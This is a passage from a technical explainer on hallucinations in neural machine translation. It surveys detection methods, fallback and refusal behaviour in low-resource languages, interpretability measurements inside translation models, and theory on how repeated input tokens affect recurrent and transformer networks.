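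Their test sets can't be used to estimate how often hallucinations occur, because they selected or constructed many of the examples, but the results do show which additions are hard to detect. In 197 English-Italian translations, human translators had marked 22 small additions. A quality-estimation model trained on artificial examples found only 4 of them. A second detector, which looks for two or more consecutive words with no counterpart in the source, found 17 but also flagged 59 other translations. Three of those 59 contained helpful clarifications that a human translator might add, such as spelling out an abbreviation unfamiliar to Italian readers. Most of the rest were flagged because of alignment errors or ordinary differences in phrasing.

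Detectors did not transfer well between generations of systems. The quality-estimation model found 80 per cent of the overgenerations in a public set of language-model translations but only 25 per cent of the hallucinations from the 2022 German-English dataset. Vasileva and Sim attribute some of the misses to short outputs in the German-English dataset that they would not call overgenerations.

### Repeated words are missing from the tests

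These studies show that people who read or write languages with little translated text are the most exposed to hallucinations. They provide almost no evidence about repeated words, because the test sentences come from encyclopedias, news, medical papers and social media, where a word typed 19 times hardly ever occurs. A system could produce no hallucinations on these tests and still translate "dog" typed 19 times as a prophecy. The tests also don't record how often users enter such strings.

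Rates for commercial services also go out of date. Bansal and colleagues tested Google Translate in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Its score for translating Somali into English, on a scale of 0 to 100 based on matching words and characters, fell from 57.5 to 37.1, then rose to 59.4. Somali was the language setting behind the "ag" outputs of 2018. Google has not explained the drop. Someone who tested nonsense strings in only one of those years could have reached a conclusion that no longer held a year later.

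### Remedies that need no account of the cause

An operator can reduce hallucinations without knowing what causes them. The easiest method is to translate the sentence again. In 2022, Guerreiro and colleagues had the same model retranslate the sources of the 200 translations that the probability score had flagged, ten times each, with random parts of the network switched off. They kept the version that the reference-free COMET rated highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33 to 85 per cent, and the number of hallucinations fell to about a third. Although COMET had been poor at spotting hallucinations, it was good at choosing among alternatives. Most of the failures were therefore due to chance in generation, since the same network could translate the sentence. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to replace, which fits their closer connection to the training data.

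A fallback system works best when it has little in common with the original. In the 2023 study, other M2M-100 models could often replace a loop with a sound translation but were less successful with detached hallucinations, probably because they were trained on the same data. NLLB and ChatGPT, which are outside the M2M-100 family, improved the failed translations more, especially in low-resource languages. NLLB was generally better than ChatGPT in low- and medium-resource languages, while ChatGPT produced almost no loops.

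A fallback helps only if another system can translate the language well. For Kanuri into English, Google Translate scored 24 BLEU out of 100 in the crisis study, twice the score of the best language model, so switching to it would probably help. For Dinka, it scored 14, against 11.5 for Gemini. Bansal and colleagues treat 30 as the minimum for usable text, so Dinka speakers have no good system to fall back on.

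Giving no translation is then safer, and some language models already do this. For each of three such models, the table shows the share of sentences for which it returned a refusal or nothing, although they were prompted only for a one-line translation.

| Direction | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinka to English | 62% | 15% | None reported |
| Kanuri to English | 35% | 7% | None reported |
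| English to Dinka | 45% | 24% | 55% |
| English to Kanuri | 37% | 9% | 79% |

Claude's refusals usefully explained that it had no reliable knowledge of Dinka. Gemini returned blanks, which may have had another cause. The study lists no refusals for GPT-5.4, the model that wrote about fingers and toes, so a newer model is not necessarily more cautious. Claude was also inconsistent, since it still attempted more than a third of the Dinka sentences.

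OpenAI's content filters sometimes had a similar effect by accident. They blocked 34 per cent of GPT-5.4-mini's translations from Dinka, and Bansal and colleagues could not tell whether the blocked text was hate speech the model had invented or was harmless.

Rejecting odd input, as Mark Liberman proposed, would deal with repeated words more directly. A program can count repetitions before the translator runs, with almost no extra computation. Rejection becomes harder to justify as the definition of "odd" widens. If a model was trained on very little Dinka, an ordinary Dinka sentence may differ as much from its training data as a random string does, so a general filter for unfamiliar text would reject sentences from the speakers who already have the fewest alternatives.

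Preference training changes the model instead of checking its input or output. Developers show the model two responses to the same source and adjust it to make the better one more probable. The better response can be a refusal. If the worse one is a hallucination the model wrote itself, the model is trained against its own error, which ordinary translation training does not do. Wang and Sennrich used a related method, minimum risk training, which removed about a fifth of the hallucinations on unfamiliar text.

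Like the training on inserted tokens that Agarwal and colleagues tried, preference training may help mainly with the kinds of input it includes. To cover repeated words, developers would have to include examples of them and decide which output they prefer for 19 copies of "dog". For Dinka, they would first need people who can tell a faithful translation from an invented one. Bansal and colleagues had no such evaluators and relied on comparisons with the English reference.

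## What measurements inside translation models show

The word "dog" may have had little influence on the prophecy after the first few words. To test such an idea, researchers estimate how much each output word depended on the source and how much on the words the model had already produced. They need a model's weights to do this, so the measurements come from networks other than Google's.

### Dividing up a prediction

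Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted a technique from image recognition called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the score of the token the model considers most probable and treats that score as one unit of "relevance" to share out. It then works backwards through the network. Each neuron hands its relevance to the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to how much each of them raised its value. Apart from a small constant term, the rule is

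R(i ← j) = R(j) × z⁺ᵢⱼ / Σₖ z⁺ₖⱼ

Here R(j) is the relevance of neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i multiplied by the weight of its connection to j. The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. If three neurons contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a neuron whose relevance is 0.4, they receive relevance of 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Attention does not have this simple form, so Voita and colleagues used a linear approximation for it.

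At every decoder layer, some of the relevance passes through attention into the encoder and ends up at the source tokens. The rest ends up at the words already written. The total stays the same at each step, so for every predicted token

source contribution + contribution of the words already written = 1.

The first word has nothing before it, so its source contribution is always 1.

Suppose a model translating "history is great" into German could produce either the correct "Geschichte ist großartig" or a detached output that begins "das Hotel liegt" ("the hotel is located"). The table breaks down the second and third words of each output, using invented numbers.

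| Word predicted | "history" | "is" | "great" | Source contribution | Words already written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ist" (correct) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| "großartig" (correct) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| "Hotel" (detached) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| "liegt" (detached) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In the correct translation, most of the relevance goes to the source, and a different source word dominates at each step. In the detached translation, most of it goes to the German words the model has already generated.

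Voita and colleagues applied the method to English-French transformers and averaged the results across 1,000 sentences. Source contribution fell gradually as a translation progressed, then dropped sharply at the symbol that marks its end. Models trained on more sentence pairs, up to 30 million, generally relied more on the source. This fits the much higher hallucination rates in languages with little translated text, but the team varied only the amount of English-French data and did not count hallucinations.

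Voita and colleagues also made the model continue the opening of an unrelated French sentence. Source contribution fell at every later position, even when the opening was a single token. It fell least in a model trained with minimum risk training, which Wang and Sennrich had found to reduce hallucinations on unfamiliar text. This supports Wang and Sennrich's account of exposure bias. However, a model that hallucinates generates its own opening after processing the source, so it may behave differently from a model given an opening by researchers.

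### What changes when a model hallucinates

Xu and colleagues tested this on hallucinations that a model had itself generated. They altered English sentences, kept the cases where the Chinese translation became a hallucination, and paired each hallucination with the adequate translation of the original sentence. This gave them 623 contrastive pairs from misspellings, 270 from capitalised words and 1,307 from inserted tokens.

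The total source contribution was slightly higher in the hallucinations, by about 0.1. The symbol that marks the end of the source received 10.8 per cent of the source contribution in hallucinations and 11.2 per cent in adequate translations. This contradicts earlier researchers, who had suspected from a few attention tables that hallucinating models concentrated on that symbol.

The source contribution was distributed differently in hallucinations. A few source tokens accounted for an unusually large share of it, especially tokens near the start of the sentence, even when the misspellings were scattered at random. The distribution also stayed almost the same from one output word to the next. Xu and colleagues measured this by comparing the source shares at neighbouring points in the output using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are identical. In the invented example, the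 similarity is 0.35 between the two words of the correct translation and 0.98 between the two words of the detached one.

A model can therefore have a high source contribution and still hallucinate. If "history" contributed 0.70 and the other two words 0.05 each at every step, the source contribution would be 0.80, as high as for "ist" in the correct translation. But the model would be relying mainly on "history" for every word it produced.

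Xu and colleagues then built a small classifier from these patterns, with nine inputs and fewer than 400 parameters. They trained it on about 1,000 translations of original and altered sentences and tested it on the natural hallucinations their annotators had identified. The table gives the results as AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random other translation. A score of 50 is no better than chance, and 100 is perfect.

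| Detector | German to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns from relevance propagation | 91.4 | 96.5 |
| The same patterns from attention weights | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| XLM-R, a large multilingual model trained on artificial hallucinations | 45.6 | 93.3 |
| The translation model's output probability | 37.7 | 49.8 |

This is good evidence that the patterns are not limited to misspelled or disrupted sentences. The unchanging distribution matters most. Without the inputs that measured it, the first detector's scores fell to 76.6 and 80.0, while removing the shares of individual source tokens barely changed AUC.

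The detector was less precise on ordinary text. In the trial on 10,000 sentences of English news, 9 of the 20 translations it ranked as most suspicious were hallucinations. It also missed some severe failures, such as a legal clause about goods shipped for an exhibition, which came out as "IN which YOU WILL BE EXCLUSIVE". The team thinks these failures occur when the model cannot translate a long stretch of rare words, and that they don't involve the unusual behaviour seen in other hallucinations. If so, the model produces detached text in at least two ways, and the detector finds only one.

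### Low source contribution as a warning

A second way to estimate source contribution, called ALTI+, needs less computation. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* explains that the output of an attention step is a sum of vectors, one for each token that feeds into it. ALTI+ gives the largest share to the vector closest to that sum. Distance is measured by adding up the differences in each coordinate, so if the sum is (3, 1) and its parts are (3, 0) and (0, 1), the parts are 1 and 3 away from it. Subtracting these distances from the sum's size, which is 4 when measured the same way, leaves 3 and 1, so the shares are 75 and 25 per cent. The method then multiplies the shares across layers to trace each prediction back to the source tokens and the words already written.

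In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022), Dale, Voita and colleagues averaged this source contribution over all the words of a translation. They tested the average on the 3,415 German-English translations that professional translators had labelled earlier that year. It detected fully detached hallucinations with an AUC of 98.7, compared with 93.5 for output probability. When each measure's threshold was set to catch 90 per cent of these hallucinations, 67 per cent of the translations flagged by source contribution were fully detached, compared with 31 per cent of those flagged by output probability.

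For all types of hallucination together, source contribution was hardly better than output probability, with an AUC of 84.9 against 83.0. This is probably because the score is an average, so a few well-supported words can offset several invented ones. Among strongly detached hallucinations, which keep some link to the source, the scores formed two clusters, one resembling fully detached text and the other ordinary errors.

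These results conflict with the slightly higher source contribution that Xu and colleagues measured. The two teams used different estimation methods, and neither tried the other's on its own translations. They also studied different hallucinations. Xu and colleagues looked at the first 15 tokens of Chinese output, which included many repetitive loops, from altered source sentences. The strongest result from Dale and colleagues concerns complete English sentences unrelated to an unaltered source. Low source contribution is therefore a good indicator of complete detachment in one German-English model, but it is not a general property of hallucinations.

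Hallucinations can be detected without looking inside the translation model. Dale and colleagues also tested LaBSE, a separate network that compares the meanings of two sentences. It did about as well as the internal measurements on fully detached hallucinations (98.5) and better on all types together (91.7). The internal measurements are useful mainly for what they suggest about how hallucinations happen.

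The same kind of estimate can help find missing content. *HalOmi* (2023), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations and omissions, includes a variant of ALTI+ that calculates how much the model used each source token. If many tokens went almost unused, the translation has probably left something out.

### How far attention has to move

In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) averaged the attention weights in the last decoder layer over the whole translation to see how much attention each source token received. They then measured how far this pattern was from a normal one.

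Optimal transport treats the two patterns as piles of earth spread over the same row of positions. The distance between them is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved multiplied by the effort of moving each unit. Guerreiro and colleagues used this idea in two ways.

One detector scores an attention pattern by how much attention would have to move between source tokens to make the pattern perfectly even, regardless of how far it moves. If a source has four tokens with attention of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, then 0.60 has to move to put 0.25 on each. For a pattern of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, only 0.05 has to move. A high score therefore means that attention is concentrated on a few tokens.

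The other detector compares the attention pattern with those of good translations of similar length by the same model, and averages the distances to the four closest. Each distance is calculated by multiplying the amount of attention that must move to make the two patterns match by the number of positions it moves, so moving 0.2 of the attention by three positions adds 0.6. This detector can find unusual patterns even when they aren't concentrated.

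| Detector (AUC) | Fully detached | Oscillatory | Strongly detached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from even attention | 96.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 |
| Distance from good translations | 88.2 | 87.8 | 77.6 |
| Both combined | 96.6 | 85.7 | 78.9 |
| Output probability | 95.6 | 71.1 | 80.2 |

The largest gain is for loops, which concentrated attention alone does not reveal well. For fully detached text, the combined detector barely improved on output probability. When set to catch 90 per cent of all hallucinations, it also wrongly flagged 48 per cent of the other translations in the dataset, though the dataset consists largely of translations that other detectors had already flagged as suspicious.

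Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, repeated the analysis in June 2026 on the same model and translations, but examined all six decoder layers at every output word. They found a mean distance from even attention of 0.296 in hallucinations and 0.249 in correct translations. They also measured how far attention moved between one output word and the next. This averaged 0.082 in hallucinations and 0.124 in correct translations, so attention moved about a third less when the model hallucinated. (The paper's background section wrongly describes low concentration as the warning sign. Its results, like the original method, point to high concentration.)

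In correct translations, attention ranged widely over the source for roughly the first quarter of the output and then settled. In hallucinations, attention was concentrated from the first word. In fully detached ones, the same source position received the most attention at nearly every step. A detector based on this alone reached an AUC of 95.7 for fully detached text but only 50.8 for loops, about the level of chance.

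The signal also depended on the layer. For fully detached text, concentration in any of the second to fifth layers gave an AUC above 93, while the first layer gave 58 and the last gave 75. For loops, concentration in the last layer was misleading, with an AUC of 37. The 75 measures something different from the 96 that Guerreiro and colleagues obtained from the last layer, because they averaged attention over the translation before measuring its distance from an even pattern, and they ignored how far the attention had to move.

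The lack of movement agrees with what Xu and colleagues found through relevance propagation, but not with their attention measurements. In their fluent hallucinations, attention moved more than in adequate translations and was spread over more tokens. Their hallucinations came from altered sentences and a different language pair, and either could explain the difference. The disagreement also raises the question of how much attention weights can show.

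### Whether attention explains a prediction

Attention weights do not always show what a prediction depends on. Each weight multiplies a vector, so a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. If a full stop has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1, it contributes 0.09. A noun with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5, over five times as much.

The encoder mixes information from the whole sentence, so its vectors do not represent single words either. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* examined a German-English model in which only 41 per cent of each final encoder vector came from the token at the same position. A weight on the vector for "history" may therefore also bring in information from "great".

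A more serious problem for the study of hallucinations is that information from the words already written can bypass attention to the source. The transformer adds this information to the result through a separate route called a residual connection. The attention weights must sum to one even when the decoder needs nothing from the source. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* found that models then put weight on the final punctuation mark or the end symbol, which add little to the result, so the words already written dominate. A reader who took the weights literally would wrongly conclude that the full stop had determined the next word.

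One common test of attention compares it with the word pairs that human annotators mark as translations of each other. In one layer of the German-English model, the error rate on this test was 47.7 per cent for attention weights and 38.8 per cent for ALTI+. These results are limited evidence against attention, because a model may need words outside the annotators' pairs, such as the noun when it chooses a French article.

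Attention in the German-English model separated fully detached hallucinations from other translations very well, so the weights must contain information about the failure. This makes it reasonable to use attention as a warning sign, but it does not show that the model based its words on the tokens with the highest weights.

The alternative methods also depend on researchers' choices. Voita and colleagues tried counting negative contributions as well as positive ones, but found the resulting patterns unreasonable and kept only the positive ones. Source contribution is therefore an estimate shaped by such choices, which is another reason to be cautious where the methods disagree.

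### Where word meanings are lost

Relevance propagation and attention concern how a model uses its source, while probing tests whether the information was available to the model at all. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, froze an English-German transformer and trained a small additional layer to predict German words from the vectors at each stage. If the small layer predicts well, the vectors at that stage contain the information it needs.

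The test data were transcribed talks, which were unlike the news the model had been trained on. At the embedding layer, where each token has its own vector before the encoder adds any context, the probe correctly predicted 39.0 per cent of the words across all the talks, but 28.6 per cent in sentences that led to hallucinations. After all six encoder layers, the figures were 43.4 and 31.5 per cent. Most of the gap was therefore present before the encoder processed the words, which suggests that the model had learned some of them poorly.

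The way Yan and colleagues selected sentences weakens this result. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it shared almost no words with the human reference, and no person checked the translations. Some of the 652 sentences they selected may have had unusually free reference translations. A probe would predict the words of such a reference poorly even if the model had translated the sentence well.

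Yan and colleagues also removed attention to the source from one decoder layer at a time. In the last layer, this reduced the gap in the probe's accuracy between all sentences and hallucinated ones from 12.7 points to 0.8, and they concluded that attention to the source was the component most affected by hallucination. But accuracy over all sentences fell from 68.0 to 5.4 per cent, which left almost no room for a gap. The experiment shows that the layer needs source information to predict the right word, but it doesn't establish that faulty attention causes hallucinations, because they measured the probe's accuracy and did not generate new translations with the altered model.

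Poorly learned words could help explain why a model fails on an unfamiliar language or subject, but they cannot by themselves explain why one extra repetition changes the output. Google Translate's output changed completely when a row of 20 Japanese "fu" characters became a row of 21, although the character's embedding is the same in both.

### Symptoms and causes

A low source contribution could cause a hallucination or result from one. The second is possible because a decoder that has begun an unrelated sentence can finish it with little help from the source. The experiment with unrelated French openings demonstrates this effect, since Voita and colleagues changed only the opening and the source contribution fell. Static attention from the first output word suggests that something goes wrong earlier, but it could be an early symptom and not a cause.

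To establish a cause, researchers have to change the suspected part of the model and see whether the hallucinations change. Dale and colleagues, Guerreiro and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues measured models without changing them, although Xu and colleagues altered the input. Onyshchuk and colleagues removed layers from a summarisation model but not from the translation model. Dale and colleagues also used source contribution to choose the best of several new translations, which worked about as well as using an external quality model. This improves the output without changing how the model produces it.

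Using a third estimation method, Tang and colleagues found that their Romanian-English model's reliance on the source was more scattered in bad translations than in good ones. They measured scatter as entropy, which is higher when many tokens share the influence. It averaged 3.91 in bad translations and 3.51 in good ones, whereas Xu and colleagues had found concentration. Tang and colleagues also came closer to a causal test by training the model further with a penalty on scatter. On the sentences that the original model had translated worst, this gave a back-translation score of 24.5 BLEU, compared with 10.7 after further training without the penalty.

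This shows that the penalty helped, but not that scattered reliance caused the hallucinations. Scores on sentences the original model translated well also rose, from 35.3 to 44.9, so the penalty seems to have improved translation generally. It also acted on every weight in the network, so it could have reduced hallucinations in a way it wasn't designed to. It would be useful to test the same penalty on a model whose reliance is too concentrated when it hallucinates, because the penalty might make those hallucinations worse.

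### A switch for starting to translate

In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct intervention, on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small decoder-only chat model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites each of the model's internal vectors as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of 16,384. A feature may correspond to a recognisable concept or task.

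The team found 1,004 features that were active in at least 60 per cent of English-Chinese translation prompts. They then kept only groups of features that pushed the model's internal vectors in almost the same direction, which left 45. Finally, they changed the activity of these features while the model was translating.

Amplifying one feature in layer 12 reduced hallucinations in all four languages tested, although the team had found it using Chinese alone.

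| English into | Hallucination rate, unchanged model | With the feature amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 19.2% | 10.4% |
| Japanese | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Russian | 29.5% | 16.4% |
| Arabic | 42.5% | 29.5% |

Switching off the selected features in layer 25 had the opposite effect, raising the rate for Chinese by 48 percentage points. Switching off features that were often active but did not push in a common direction made little difference, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the increase.

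This is good evidence of cause, but mostly for a different kind of failure from the prophecy. Wu and colleagues counted output in the wrong language, empty output and refusals as hallucinations, along with other unfaithful translations, and used a language model to judge the outputs. Amplifying the feature also made the model write introductory labels such as "Translation:" more often. For Arabic, the share of outputs with such a label rose from 46 to 77 per cent. The feature appears to help the model start translating. A chat model can fail to start because it can do many other things with a text, as users of Google Translate's Advanced mode found. A dedicated translation system has only one task, so it may have no equivalent feature.

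The finding carried over only in part, even among chat models. Wu and colleagues used the small model's features to pick out training examples that it had trouble recognising as translation tasks. Training a larger Gemma model on 50,000 of these reduced its hallucination rate to 0.6 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for random examples. For a LLaMA model from Meta, the rate was 0.3 per cent with the selected examples and 0.2 per cent with random ones, so the method had no advantage.

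### Measuring repeated input

None of these experiments used one word repeated many times as input. Researchers could apply the same methods to such input in any model with open weights, but some of the results would be hard to interpret.

If the encoder gives 19 copies of "dog" almost identical vectors, the decoder receives almost the same average wherever it places its attention. Concentrated attention would then not mean that the decoder was ignoring part of the source. A faithful translation could repeat the word for "dog" while attending to the same copy every time, so a detector that compares attention with the patterns of ordinary good translations might flag a correct translation as a hallucination.

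Total source contribution would be easier to interpret. If it fell steadily through a prophecy but stayed high when the model copied "dog", that would support the idea that the decoder was continuing its own English. It would not show why the model started the prophecy, which depends partly on whether the vectors become almost identical as the number of copies grows.

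## What theory predicts when a token is repeated many times

Mathematics can partly answer whether 19 copies of "dog" end up with almost identical vectors, and the answer depends on the type of network. A recurrent network updates a running state with each copy, while a transformer uses attention to draw on all the copies at once. In both, a long run of one token can erase information about how many copies there were or what came before them.

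### Recurrent networks

Google's 2016 system used LSTM layers, which are recurrent. If h(t) is the state of the bottom layer after t copies and x is the vector for the repeated token, the next copy gives

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x).

Because the input x never changes, the layer applies the same function to its previous state at every step. The state may settle at one value, cycle through several, or behave chaotically, meaning it never repeats and tiny differences in it grow.

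A single unit with one weight, w, is enough to show settling and cycling. Leaving out the constant contribution of x, the rule becomes

h(t+1) = tanh(w × h(t)),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The table gives the state for three weights, starting from h = 0.1.

| Copies | w = 0.5 | w = 1.1 | w = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.110 | −0.291 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.120 | 0.703 |
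| 3 | 0.012 | 0.131 | −0.971 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.235 | 0.995 |
| 24 | below 0.0001 | 0.452 | 0.995 |
| 25 | below 0.0001 | 0.460 | −0.995 |

With w = 0.5, each copy roughly halves the state, so it settles at zero and the number of copies soon stops mattering. Google Translate sometimes gave the wrong number of words for repeated input. In April 2017, a reader of Language Log entered "he" ten times as English and got seven copies of "él" in Spanish. Another entered "buffalo" seven times and got eight Russian words for it. Both translations had the right meaning but the wrong number of words, as you would expect if the state had settled, though other faults could have the same effect. At 26 copies of "he", the Spanish broke down into "El hee heeeeeeeeeeeee heehe".

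With w = −3, the state ends up alternating between about 0.995 and −0.995. Odd and even counts leave the unit in opposite states, so one more copy of the token always changes the state greatly, however long the input is.

With w = 1.1, the state rises slowly. Suppose the decoder wrote one sentence when the state was below 0.455 and another when it was above. The output would stay the same up to 24 copies and change at the 25th, where one of the changes in the Thai series occurred. The match is contrived, since a suitable weight and threshold would put the change at almost any count.

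These examples show how repetition can produce plateaus and jumps, but they don't prove that Google's outputs arose this way. An LSTM has many interacting units, and Google's decoder used attention to draw on the states at every position, not only the last. Combining the states can hide a jump in the last one. With w = −3, the last state swings from −0.995 to 0.995 between 19 and 20 copies, but the plain average of all the states moves only from about −0.03 to 0.02.

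Chaos would make the output even harder to predict. A single tanh unit cannot be chaotic, because its output moves in only one direction as its input increases, but several connected units can be. However, hallucination does not require chaos, since the chaos-free network that Agarwal and colleagues tested hallucinated more than the ordinary one.

### Attention spread over many copies

A transformer has no running state that could settle or cycle as it reads. Repetition affects it by taking attention away from everything else. Suppose a language model's prompt starts with k tokens of instruction, followed by n copies of one word, and each instruction token has an attention score D points higher than each copy. Attention turns scores into weights through exponentials, so each instruction token counts for e^D times as much as a copy. The instruction's share of the attention is therefore

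k e^D / (k e^D + n).

With k = 5 and D = 3, each instruction token counts for about 20 copies, yet the share still shrinks towards zero.

| Copies of the word | Instruction's share of attention |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 19 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

The instruction's share of the attention falls to half when n reaches k e^D, which is about 100 copies here. At 19 copies its share is still 84 per cent, so dilution of this strength would hardly affect an input as short as the one that produced the prophecy. If the instruction had no advantage in score, its share at 19 copies would be only 21 per cent.

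Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved a general version of this result. Softmax is the name of the operation that turns scores into weights. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, every weight α among n tokens satisfies

e^(−δ) / n ≤ α ≤ e^δ / n.

A token's share of attention reaches its upper limit when its score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible. As n grows, both the upper and lower limits approach zero, so no token can keep a fixed share. A transformer with a finite vocabulary cannot prevent this by producing ever larger scores, because its layers map bounded sets of vectors to bounded sets, which keeps the scores bounded too. Attention over all the tokens must therefore eventually spread out.

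Attention can stay concentrated on one token even in a very long text. Veličković and colleagues gave two sizes of Gemma, Google's open language model, a computer program of about 4,000 tokens. In the smaller model, the spread δ averaged 5.69 across the attention heads, the separate attention operations that run in parallel. At that value, no token can receive more than about 7 per cent of the attention in a text of 4,000 tokens. For a text of 19 tokens, the formula gives an upper limit well above 100 per cent, so it places no restriction on attention. The largest δ they measured in that model was 14.78, and a head with that value could still put about 72 per cent of its attention on one token in a text of a million.

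They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest of up to 16 numbers and report its label, one of ten. Accuracy was 98.6 per cent with 16 numbers, but fell to 81.3 per cent with 256, 53.8 per cent with 1,024 and 12.4 per cent with 16,384, little better than guessing. Dispersion probably explains only part of the fall, because the numbers came from a fixed range, so the largest ones lay closer together as the set grew, which made the task itself harder. Sharpening the attention whenever it became too spread out raised accuracy with 1,024 numbers only to 57.7 per cent.

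### Telling 19 copies from 20

A model that counts or copies repeated words has to distinguish n copies from n + 1. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that this becomes harder as n grows in decoder-only models, which predict the next token from the final vector of the last token. When the text ends in a repeated token, each additional copy changes that vector less than the one before. They call this representational collapse. Their proof assumes that the influence of token positions fades to zero as the distance between tokens grows.

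Computers store these vectors with limited precision, so two vectors that are close enough are stored as the same numbers. In a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the vectors for a row of ones and for the same row with an extra one came near this limit at a length of around 50. The vectors stayed apart at greater lengths when the digits varied. Adding a comma after every third digit in a row of ones also kept the vectors well separated.

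Barbero and colleagues saw related failures in Gemini 1.5, although they couldn't measure its vectors. When they asked it for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero, it was answering "one" by the time the row reached about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first. When they asked it to sum or count a row of ones, it gave 100 far more often than any other answer, so it was probably estimating rather than counting.

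The difference between the first and last digit fits a second effect called over-squashing, a term from research on networks that process graphs. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) describes it as too much information being compressed into fixed-size vectors. In a decoder-only model, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so information from an early token can reach the final vector by many routes. With five tokens and three attention layers, the first token has 15 routes to the final vector and the last has one. A route's strength depends on the attention weights along it. If the ones take most of the attention at the last position, the final zero has little influence on the answer because it has no other route.

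These two effects oppose each other for an instruction at the start of a prompt. The instruction has more routes than later tokens, but each route carries less as the number of copies grows. Barbero and colleagues derived their limit on a token's influence by treating the attention weights as independent of the input, so the limit doesn't give the point at which the two effects balance.

Representational collapse would make outputs stop changing as copies accumulate, because a model that cannot distinguish two inputs has to treat them alike. This could explain plateaus and miscounts, but it doesn't explain Google Translate's sudden change at the 21st "fu" well, because some part of the network must still have distinguished 20 copies from 21.

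### Why a long run comes to resemble one token

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, considered a text of k fixed tokens followed by n copies of one token. They showed that as n grows, the vector of the last copy converges to the vector that token has when it is the entire text.

The argument for one layer follows from the shares above. Let v be the vector that each copy contributes to the average, and p the share of attention on the prefix. At the last copy, attention returns

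p × (average of the prefix vectors) + (1 − p) × v.

For the token alone, the output is v. The output with the prefix differs from this by p times the gap between the prefix average and v. If no vector is longer than r, the difference is at most 2rp. With the shares in the earlier example, that limit is about 0.18r at 1,000 copies and 0.02r at 10,000.

Later layers preserve the result because small differences in a layer's input cause only limited differences in its output. The published proof is loose at this step because it treats the next layer's output as if it depended only on the last copy. Attention also draws on earlier copies, whose vectors still depend partly on the prefix. The conclusion still holds because, for any chosen threshold, only a fixed number of these vectors differ by more than that threshold, and their combined attention weight also shrinks towards zero.

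The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is causal masking, which means that a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so adding copies at the end leaves the vectors of earlier copies unchanged. The second is that the positional encoding, the information a transformer uses to tell positions apart, is bounded and affects only the queries and keys, the vectors from which the model computes attention scores. It must not alter the values, the vectors that attention averages. Position can then change how much weight each copy gets, but every copy in the first layer still contributes the same v.

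LLaMA models meet the second condition because their rotary encoding rotates only the queries and keys according to position. The original 2017 transformer does not meet it, because its position numbers also enter the values, so 19 copies of "dog" contribute 19 different vectors. The theorem therefore doesn't cover many of the older translation models, even apart from how their encoders read the input.

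Yona and colleagues tested the prediction in LLaMA-2 with the words "cat", "dog", "the" and "bla". After a short prefix and 500 copies of a word, the first attention layer's output had moved close to its output for that word alone. This supports the one-layer argument for inputs of a practical length, but it does not measure how close the final predictions were.

In a decoder-only translator, the theorem implies that an instruction to translate would stop affecting the prediction directly after a long enough run of "dog", and the model would continue as though "dog" were the whole text. If the prompt ended with another line, such as "English translation:", the last token would no longer be a copy and the theorem would not apply directly. The copies would still draw attention away from the instruction, but the closing line might be enough to make the model translate.

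### Loops in the output

Repetition in a model's own output can instead make a word more likely to recur. According to *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the probability of repeating a passage rises with each repetition. Greedy decoding makes such a loop hard to leave because it always picks the most probable word.

Language models contain copying circuits, which use attention to find earlier occurrences of the current word and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Each time the model repeats a phrase, it creates more matches for these circuits to copy from, which can make further repetition more likely. Suppose a circuit gives each match an attention score 3 points above the other tokens in a stretch of 100 tokens. One match then receives 17 per cent of the attention, three together receive 38 per cent, and ten together receive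 69 per cent.

*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tests this effect in speech models that listen and speak at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up in the conversation, and counted how often the model used it in the next 20 seconds. Both models used it more often after more insertions. In one of them, the word that came to dominate a loop was already becoming more frequent before the loop began. Because the researchers inserted "purple" themselves, the insertion result is good evidence that recent repetition causes more repetition, though translation models might respond less strongly.

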